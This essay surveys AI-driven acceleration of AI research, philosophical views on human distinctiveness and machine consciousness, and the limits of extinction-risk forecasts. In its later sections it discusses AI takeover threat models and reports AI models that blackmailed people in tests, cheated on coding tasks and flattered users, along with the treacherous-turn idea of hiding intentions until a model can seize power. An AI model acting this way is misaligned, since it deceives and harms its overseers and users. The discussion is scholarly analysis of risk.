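The companies' own figures suggest that their laboratories have adopted AI quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this sped up its work. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. The company says that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without help, has not arrived and is "not inevitable".

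In September Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. The same month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

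These figures are strong evidence that AI can contribute to AI research, but much weaker evidence of how much it speeds that research up. Suppose researchers used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI now does 80 per cent of that work instantly. The research then takes 68 per cent as long as before, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast, provided that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds it up. The real gain could be smaller, because people write more code when it takes less effort. Both companies also have an interest in appearing to be ahead.

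*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the most direct treatment of the loop, uses a series of models of AI progress to show that the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI that is 10 per cent better adds 5 per cent to the effective research effort (an elasticity of 0.5), and that 5 per cent more effort eventually makes the AI 4 per cent better (an elasticity of 0.8). The product is 0.4, so an initial gain of 10 per cent leads to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 17 per cent. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, as in the simpler model when k is above 1.

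Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but appear to be getting stronger. This fits the companies' figures, since AI can speed up research considerably without starting a runaway process. It also supports Thorstad's position for the present but not for the future, because the elasticities can change as AI takes over more of the work. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, two of these researchers explain that they want to know whether to expect AI's capabilities to accelerate.

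### The measurement that would settle it

Faster progress alone would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people. Researchers would need to hold both constant and see how long each further doubling takes as AI does more of the research. They would also need a unit that doesn't depend on anyone's scale of intelligence. One candidate is efficiency, measured by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. In the model above, with c at 0.5, the first three doublings take these times:

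| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 20 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| k = 1 | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| k = 1.5 | 14 months | 10 months | 7 months |

If the intervals between improvements kept shrinking while staff and chips stayed fixed, the loop of AI improving AI would be sustaining itself. If the intervals kept lengthening, Thorstad would be right that the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. An AI company could find out sooner by giving several teams the same chips and goal but different generations of AI assistants, then comparing how much each team improved training efficiency. Outsiders have to rely on published scores, which make it hard to separate the effect of more chips from that of better research. Epoch AI says its method for detecting acceleration was built for a single sharp change of pace and needs work to detect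 a gradual one.

Measuring training efficiency would settle only the question about growth. To find out whether the gains spread to everything else people can do, researchers would also have to run Epoch's test on a skill that nobody had trained the models for.

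## What would be left of being human?

Carl Linnaeus named our species *Homo sapiens*, "wise human", in 1758. If machines became better than people at most kinds of thinking, the name would no longer describe what sets humans apart. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Tegmark and Harari each offer another description, and the choice between them affects how much people would lose by being surpassed.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes humans as the species that seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its current limits. By that description, someone who moved their mind into better hardware would still be human, and biology would be a stage that people pass through. The description easily includes posthumans, but it is an odd account of everyone else, since a contented gardener who wants no upgrade is no less human than an inventor.

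Bostrom's comparison of Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill suggests that he sees the human mind as occupying a small corner of a huge space of possible minds. That makes humans unusual, but not better or worse than other possible minds.

Near the end of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark suggests that we rename ourselves *Homo sentiens*, since machines may soon surpass us in sapience, the ability to think intelligently. Sentience is the ability to have experiences, such as tasting coffee or seeing red, and he thinks a universe without experience would have no meaning, however intelligent its machines were. But he also thinks consciousness doesn't depend on any particular material, so a machine might one day be sentient too, and dogs presumably already are. The new name therefore works better as a statement of what matters about humans than as a claim that only humans are sentient.

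Harari describes a human as an algorithm that is losing its authority. In the Davos talk that dig.watch transcribed, he said that many people identify with the stream of words in their heads. He asked his listeners to catch the next word that came to mind and say where it had come from. If they couldn't, he suggested, they had little reason to dismiss AI as "glorified autocomplete". He warned that if people keep defining themselves by their ability to think in words, their "identity will collapse". In his view, feeling and the wisdom that words can't express might still give humans a place, which is close to Tegmark's position.

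### The assumption behind the four descriptions

All four authors use the idea that what matters in a person is information processing, though they rely on it to different degrees. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern. Bostrom assumes that a running program can be a person when he estimates how many digital people the future could hold. Tegmark thinks consciousness is how some information processing feels. Harari presents the idea as the current teaching of the life sciences, but he ends *Homo Deus* by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms.

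Grba calls the underlying theory computationalism, the view that the mind is a computer and that mental processes are essentially computations. He traces it to Turing and, further back, to Descartes, who separated the mind from the body. The comparison with Descartes is only partly fair, because he thought a mind could exist without matter, whereas computationalists think it needs matter but that many kinds will do.

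Suppose the theory is wrong, and only a living body can feel anything. The four authors would lose different things:

| Author | What would fall | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Survival by moving a mind into a computer | Longer life through medicine |
| Bostrom | The value of a future full of digital people | The danger from a machine that feels nothing |
| Tegmark | Conscious life in silicon | *Homo sentiens*, which no computer could then claim to be |
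| Harari | The claim that organisms are algorithms | The loss of jobs and authority to unconscious systems |

The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction doesn't depend on machines having feelings. But if computers can't feel, extinction would be a greater loss, because people couldn't console themselves with the thought of worthy successors. A world that only computers inherited would be like the society Bostrom imagines in *Superintelligence*, which he compares to a Disneyland without children because it has dazzling technology but nobody there to enjoy it.

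### The case that the material doesn't matter

Computationalism is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Anything that reliably catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it's made of wood, wire or glue. Similarly, on this view, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by injury and to cause distress and an effort to get away. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours, so pain can't be one particular kind of human brain state. Computationalists add that the roles that define mental states are computational, so a computer could fill them.

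In a 1995 paper on "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), Chalmers gave the best-known argument for extending this to consciousness. He imagines an operation like Moravec's, except that the surgeon replaces one neuron at a time with a chip that affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. The patient's behaviour therefore never changes. If chips can't support experience, hers must either vanish at a single replacement, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually. Halfway through a gradual fade, she would be rational and attentive but wrong about her own experience, insisting that she saw bright red when she experienced only a dull pink. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than her experience staying the same.

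People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients with brain damage are blind and deny it. But those patients' thinking is disturbed in other ways, while Chalmers's patient has nothing wrong with her except the supposed fading. The argument makes it plausible that silicon could be conscious, if the chips could do everything the neurons did.

### Seth: consciousness and staying alive

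The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that they could. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that brains don't have the clean division between program and machine that engineers build into computers. A neuron sends signals, but it also burns fuel, responds to the chemicals around it and constantly rebuilds itself, and these activities affect its signals. A replacement that did all of this might have to be a living cell. The thought experiment would then show only that one can replace living neurons with other living neurons.

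In *Being You* (2021), Seth argues that because the brain receives only electrical signals, it has to guess what caused them, and that what people see is its best guess. In his theory, the brain also predicts the state of the body, including heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, to keep them within the limits needed for survival. Seth thinks emotions, and the basic feeling of being a self, arise from these predictions about the body. A language model also makes predictions, but it doesn't have to get them right to stay alive. He therefore suspects that consciousness depends on life and that present AI systems are very unlikely to be conscious, though he doesn't claim to have proved either.

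A functionalist can reply that regulating a body is itself a function, which a robot that had to find energy and repair its own parts might also perform. Seth answers that life involves more than regulation, because metabolism is a physical process, and a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, so the comparison can't settle whether consciousness is more like digestion or calculation. Every conscious creature known so far is alive, but this is weak evidence that consciousness requires life, because they all also evolved and all contain carbon.

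Someone can reject computationalism without believing that consciousness requires biology. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Grba lists with Seth among computationalism's opponents, favours integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. On that theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a whole brain perfectly, but a machine with circuits wired like a brain might have a great deal.

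### Vallor: what a mirror can't do

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems trained on human data to mirrors. On her view, a language model's fluent text is no more the work of a second mind than a reflection is a second face. This objection doesn't depend on the details of neurons. The systems also reflect the past, because their data record what people have already said and done, and they amplify the voices that appear most often in the data.

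Vallor thinks this matters most in moral life, which involves more than giving correct answers. People become honest, brave or patient through practice. They are accountable for what they do, and they can decide to change. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that people have to keep making their own lives. A society that let systems trained on its past make its choices would lose practice in choosing just when new problems required it. The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired Harari's talk, had a similar worry that students who overuse ChatGPT lose their ability to think critically, though she was describing what she had observed in teaching and gave no measurements.

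In an essay for the magazine Noema the same year, Vallor objected to the word "superhuman". OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Treating that as a measure of humanity reduces people to the tasks an employer would pay for, and leaves out things like sitting up all night with a frightened child.

Vallor's mirror metaphor is a poor guide to what AI can do. AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol, for example, did not reflect expert play. Her point about responsibility still holds, because a machine that finds a new answer doesn't have to live with the consequences. But her argument is stronger on what people lose by delegating than on whether a machine could ever be a moral agent. Today's systems learn from old data, but that doesn't rule out a future system with commitments and a history of its own.

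### Thinking, consciousness and worth

Harari's warning about collapsing identity conflates three questions: whether machines can think, whether they can be conscious, and whether human worth depends on either.

If thinking means drawing conclusions and solving problems, machines already do some of it, and Pinker and Alexander disagree about how far they will get. Seth's and Koch's objections hardly affect this, because they concern experience rather than problem-solving.

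Whether machines can be conscious is much harder to test. A system trained on human reports of feeling would produce similar reports whether or not it felt anything, so its own testimony is weak evidence. As Harari said at Davos, an AI can read countless love poems and then describe love better than any lover, but its description would still be "just words".

Human worth is also a separate question. Harari invokes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but Descartes used it to prove that he existed, not that he was worth more than anyone else. A machine that thinks better than we do would not make our existence less certain. Descartes also counted willing, imagining and sensing as thinking, so he meant more than arranging words. If worth rose with intelligence, a physicist would be worth more than a cleaner, and a newborn baby would be worth very little. Hardly anyone accepts this about people,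 so it is hard to see why a clever machine should make it true.

The main accounts of human worth don't rank people by ability, so none of them implies that a person matters less because a machine is cleverer. Followers of Kant base worth on the capacity to act for reasons, utilitarians give weight to the capacity to suffer, and many religious people believe that God made humans in his image. Under the first two accounts, however, some machines might come to matter too, and people might then have to share money, energy and political rights with them. Whether machines can be conscious therefore matters more to what humans might owe them than to what humans are worth.

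People can still be valued when they are no longer useful. Tracey pointed out that nobody would value a robot that outran Usain Bolt the way they value Bolt, because they care about the struggle behind a human achievement. Harari replied that an investor may sympathise with a human financial adviser but will follow a machine if its advice is better. Both are right, because spectators want to watch a person compete, while investors want good returns. Most people are paid for the results of their work, as the adviser is, so most could lose their bargaining power even if human achievement remained admired.

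### How people have reacted so far

Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts how AI would change people by 2035. The canvass ran from 27 December 2024 to 1 February 2025, according to the Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035*. A majority expected "deep and meaningful" or even "dramatic" change in native human capacities and behaviour. Nearly 200 wrote essays, most of them worried. One contributor, Eric Saund, wrote on the Imagining the Digital Future Center's site that people will have to redefine what is special about being human, and that "it sure won't be 'intelligence'". In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*, the university calls the canvass nonscientific and the sample non-random. The results therefore show what some well-informed people fear, but can't establish how common the fear is among experts.

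The same centre surveyed American adults in July 2025. *Public views on being human in 2035* (Rainy, 2025) reports that 52 per cent expected AI's effect on human capacities to be revolutionary or deep and meaningful, 38 per cent expected clear and distinct change, and 10 per cent expected barely perceptible or inconsequential change. Respondents thought the effects would be mostly negative.

Thinking about AI may already change how people see humanity. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants in all. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes the first two. The researchers listed ten human attributes that AI seemed to share, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality, love and relationships. A group of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 others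 then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a later study, merely mentioning AI's advances had the same effect.

The researchers had also expected people to downgrade logic and language, but that didn't happen. People seem to have given more weight to feeling and morality without deciding that reason had never mattered, which is closer to Tegmark's proposal than to the collapse Harari fears. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they ask whether people who use such systems every day will stop reacting this way. Some traits on the "distinctive" list may also stop being distinctive, since a chatbot can already seem to have a personality.

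Studies of art have found a similar defence. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made, because they thought it less creative and felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believed only humans can be creative. *Moving the Goal Posts* reported an online experiment in which people who had first judged an AI-made sculpture relied more on standards that apply less well to AI when they then judged a human-made one.

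People also tend to connect intelligence with goodness, although under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis one doesn't imply the other. In a pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) told some of their 331 British participants that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence, and told the others that experts expected it never to match it. The first group expected future AI to be more moral, with an average rating of 3.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.57 in the second group. The averages differed by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48), close to the 0.5 that researchers usually call a medium effect. Yet even the first group expected AI to be less moral than the average human.

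Perhaps a common rival would also make human groups seem more alike. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies of this idea, with 3,312 participants. In one, 323 people read either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were just a fad. Those who read that robots were taking jobs reported less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations (d = 0.22). With an effect of that size, a random member of this group would be less anxious than a random member of the other about 56% of the time. In another study, participants divided bonuses averaging $100 among workers in an imaginary community. They gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers when all the workers were human, but $1.29 less when some were robots.

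The effect was not reliable. In the fifth study, 583 people wrote about robots, an anxious moment or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots identified with, on average, one more of twelve human groups, but their overall prejudice was no lower. Outside the laboratory, automation may do the opposite. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* notes that the countries automating fastest have high levels of prejudice. It reports the researchers' explanation that people unite against a robot they can see replacing them, but blame other people when jobs disappear gradually and without an obvious cause.

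Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that seeing humanlike qualities in AI can make people more accepting of poor treatment of workers. They showed 195 people a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it, and were then more willing to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, house them in tiny capsule rooms and track their movements (d = 0.38). In a later study, 280 people read that AI was either good or poor at understanding emotions. Those who read that it was good placed an average person lower on a 100-point scale from mindless object to fully developed human (78 against 83). They were also more likely to choose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses (65 per cent against 52).

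Kim and McGill explain that when a machine seems to have feelings, people think of it as closer to human and also come to see humans as more like machines. This is compatible with the findings of Santoro and Monin, who asked which attributes are essential to being human. People can value love more highly in theory and still see less of an inner life in a warehouse worker. An AI that was good at medical diagnosis but not at emotions did not make people see others as less human. When Kim and McGill told participants that the dancing robot also had X-ray and infrared vision, the effect reversed (d = −0.37), apparently because the robot now seemed a different kind of thing. If that result extends from unusual senses to unusual minds, an obviously alien superintelligence would threaten people's regard for one another less than a friendly chatbot does.

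These experiments measured reactions to an article, a video or a short task. Harari's greatest worry at Davos was children who might talk mostly to AI from birth, which he called the "biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* is a research project on how prolonged use affects people's expectations of other humans. Its starting point is that little is known about this.

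## Why an extinction claim is not an ordinary forecast

Nobody can run an experiment to test whether AI will kill everyone. People who worry about extinction often state a probability instead, which they call their p(doom), and this makes the claim look like a weather or election forecast.

A good forecast includes an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the event happened, so that people can score it. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that the Met Office will record at least a millimetre of rain at Heathrow tomorrow, anyone can score her forecast the day after.

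The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to each of ten events, and two of them happen. Those two add (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each, and the other eight add (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 each. The total is 1.6, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.16. Someone who said 50 per cent throughout would score 0.25, and someone who said 0 would score 0.20. She does best because her probabilities matched how often the events occurred, which forecasters call calibration. A single question would have shown very little, because a forecaster who gives 20 per cent to an event that then happens may have been wrong or just unlucky.

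### Only survivors keep score

Imagine a hundred Earths, each with a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity this century, and suppose it does so on ten of them. One forecaster says 10 per cent for every Earth and another says 0. An observer who could see all hundred would give the first a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.10. Lower is better, so the first would win, as she should. But only the 90 surviving Earths would have anyone left to score the forecasts, and people there would give her 0.01 and her rival a perfect 0.

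People can only score a forecast of extinction if they survive, so the lowest probability always gets the best score, however great the danger was. No one would be alive to score a correct forecast. Survivors can still mark down a confident forecast that has a date. Someone who gave a 90 per cent probability to extinction by 2030 would get a very poor Brier score of 0.81 in 2031. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim has no date, so survivors can't mark it down in this way.

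Kinds of doom short of extinction would leave witnesses. People who had lost control of their future to machines could record the loss, though they could never establish that it was permanent. Because "doom" can mean extinction or one of these other outcomes, two people who compare their p(doom) may be giving odds on different events. Related terms are vague too. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition.

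### Where a probability could come from

If nobody can score the forecast afterwards, any reason to trust it has to come from how the forecaster arrived at it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that three possible sources for a probability (past frequencies, a model and personal judgement) all fail here.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident rate of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unique, but that forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for geopolitics, but think AI extinction is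 much further from anything on record. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only present technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

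A good model can make up for missing data. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalents are estimates of the computing power a machine would need to match a brain, such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than the asteroid model's, and even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control the machine.

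That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament in 2022, specialists and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk. Few changed their minds, and the middle half of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, for example that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

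Narayanan and Kapoor also question trusting extinction forecasts because the forecaster has been right before. They argue that skill with elections need not carry over to extinction, and that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but her habit worsens her average Brier score by only about 0.0000003, far less than luck does. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

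That number is so large partly because the imagined forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough on the same assumptions. A checker could also look at the 1 per cent answers alone. If the cautious forecaster gave 1 per cent to 2,000 events and ten of them happened instead of the expected twenty, her exaggeration would be fairly plain. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration, but their point holds for extinction because nobody has a list of 2,000 similar events to check.

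Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring. But there is so little evidence about AI extinction that forecasters could score well by staying close to the last published median. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the median was accurate.

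Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These are reasons to treat the figures with caution, but they don't show how large any bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

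Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify to those who doubt it. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) blamed their argument on a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can have degrees of belief about unique events.

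### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to make his own estimate easier to examine by breaking it into steps and giving each one a probability that assumed all the earlier steps were true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which he first made public in April 2021, concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do.

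| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unwanted ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unwanted ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
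| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points increases it to about 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to about 2 per cent. Few people could say confidently whether they would give step 3 a probability of 40 or 50 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 per cent. The table therefore records one careful person's judgement in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

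Carlsmith didn't claim to have made a strict forecast. He wrote that his steps were too imprecise for a prediction market, and that he gave numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" would have been even less informative. Step 4 comes closest to having a resolution criterion, since economists could at least try to add up the damage (he equates $1 trillion with about six Hurricane Katrinas). No observation could settle step 6, because it is a judgement of value.

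A long chain of steps also tends to produce a low probability, because people hesitate to give any step 99 per cent and so each extra step lowers the result. Carlsmith tested for this by restating the argument in three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate.

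The chain also describes only one kind of route to disaster. Carlsmith calls his 5 per cent a lower bound and would add a point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't meet every step in the chain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a broader complaint, similar to one by Soares, that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe when he could have asked what has to happen for lasting safety. Suppose lasting safety requires four things to go right, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before. The chance of safety is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, which leaves a risk of 59 per cent. Someone who found these four numbers as natural as Carlsmith's six would hold contradictory beliefs, and it would be worth working through both chains to find the conflict.

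The method of combining guesses also affects the estimate. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent. Suppose a person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product) is 1 per cent. The ordinary average is the right one for a bet or a policy, because it is the probability of the event after accounting for the person's uncertainty.

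### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments have to choose a policy, even if that policy is to do nothing, whether or not anyone can justify a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where they published their essay, Aryeh Englander asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, and how they can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary when the odds are so uncertain.

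A government often only needs to know whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and the government, crudely, values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent should support it, and so should someone who puts the risk at a hundredth of that. But they would disagree about a ban that cost $50 trillion and removed half of the risk, because it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1.25 per cent. An unreliable estimate can therefore be enough to justify cheap precautions but not drastic ones, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion.

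According to another comment on the essay, a 5 per cent risk "from AI" is hard to interpret because it might already include the precautions that people expect to take. An official who dropped those precautions because 5 per cent sounds low would then raise the risk. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, because asteroids don't respond to policy, and climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. The difficulty would be worse in Jedlička's scenario, where a frightened public believes the prediction and stops the technology.

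Stated probabilities have other uses. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let readers track who is consistently right about AI progress. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's chain into a model that readers can adjust, partly to help people who disagree understand each other. Two people with totals of 2 and 40 per cent might find that nearly all of the difference comes from step 3, and could then argue about that step without either having to trust the total.

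### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on a calculated number than on a theory of what training does to an AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none about earlier ones. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.

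Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's motives because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The biscuits might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is of limited help because people know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. They have no such experience of superintelligences, so the reference class is still missing.

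Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from present systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, counters that hardly any human told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims would have adopted Grok's persona. Both sides are interpreting these cases after the fact, and the cases would be much stronger evidence if either side had said beforehand which faults its theory ruled out. The argument about alien motives may also matter less than both sides assume, since an ordinary selfish human with more power than everyone else combined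 would be dangerous too.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in an AI directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay replies that developers choose only a measure of error and a simple rule for reducing it, not the individual numbers. Both descriptions are accurate, so the comparison with evolution doesn't show how closely a system's motives will match what the developers wanted.

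Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer as cars and aeroplanes did, through repeated testing and repair, and they say that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They think AI systems will pass through a middle stage in which people can notice problems and correct them, rather than leap suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. They compare this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. The LessWrong reply points out that no present model could survive without people or seize power, so, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a model's good behaviour now would be weak evidence of how it would behave if it could. Behaviour in the middle stage would be much more informative.

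The essay's harshest charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's method is closer to theology than to science, because they reason at length about all-powerful beings that don't exist. Bareis and colleagues make a milder version of this criticism about the whole field, writing that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. Another commenter on the forum replies that logical arguments count as evidence too. If a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers, a cleverer machine might do so as well. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it gives little indication of how likely it is. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* reaches a similar conclusion. It agrees with Barnett and colleagues that predictions should be testable and is wary of assigning doom a high probability, but it does not treat the pessimists' disagreements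 with one another as strong evidence of safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people lived, so calling their claim "unfalsifiable" is a little too strong. But nobody should run that test to settle an argument. The optimists have the same problem, because they trust that repeated repairs will work, and nobody has tested this on a system that could defeat its makers. A commenter on an early version of Carlsmith's report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, asked the optimists what the world would look like if the danger were real, and what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate.

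Betting doesn't solve the problem either. A pessimist can't collect winnings after extinction, so the optimist has to pay first and get the money back with interest if the world survives. In the forum discussion, one optimist priced a bet running from 2026 to 2035. He assumed that his money could otherwise grow by 7.5 per cent a year and that there was a 25 per cent chance the other person would fail to repay him for ordinary reasons, so he would need to get back at least 2.56 times his stake. Also allowing for a 1 per cent chance of extinction would have raised the figure only to 2.59, so the price of such a bet depends almost entirely on interest rates and trust.

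### RAND's necessary conditions

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, avoided probabilities because it doubted that estimates of extinction risk were much use to policymakers. The team started instead from a hypothesis it could try to disprove, which was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

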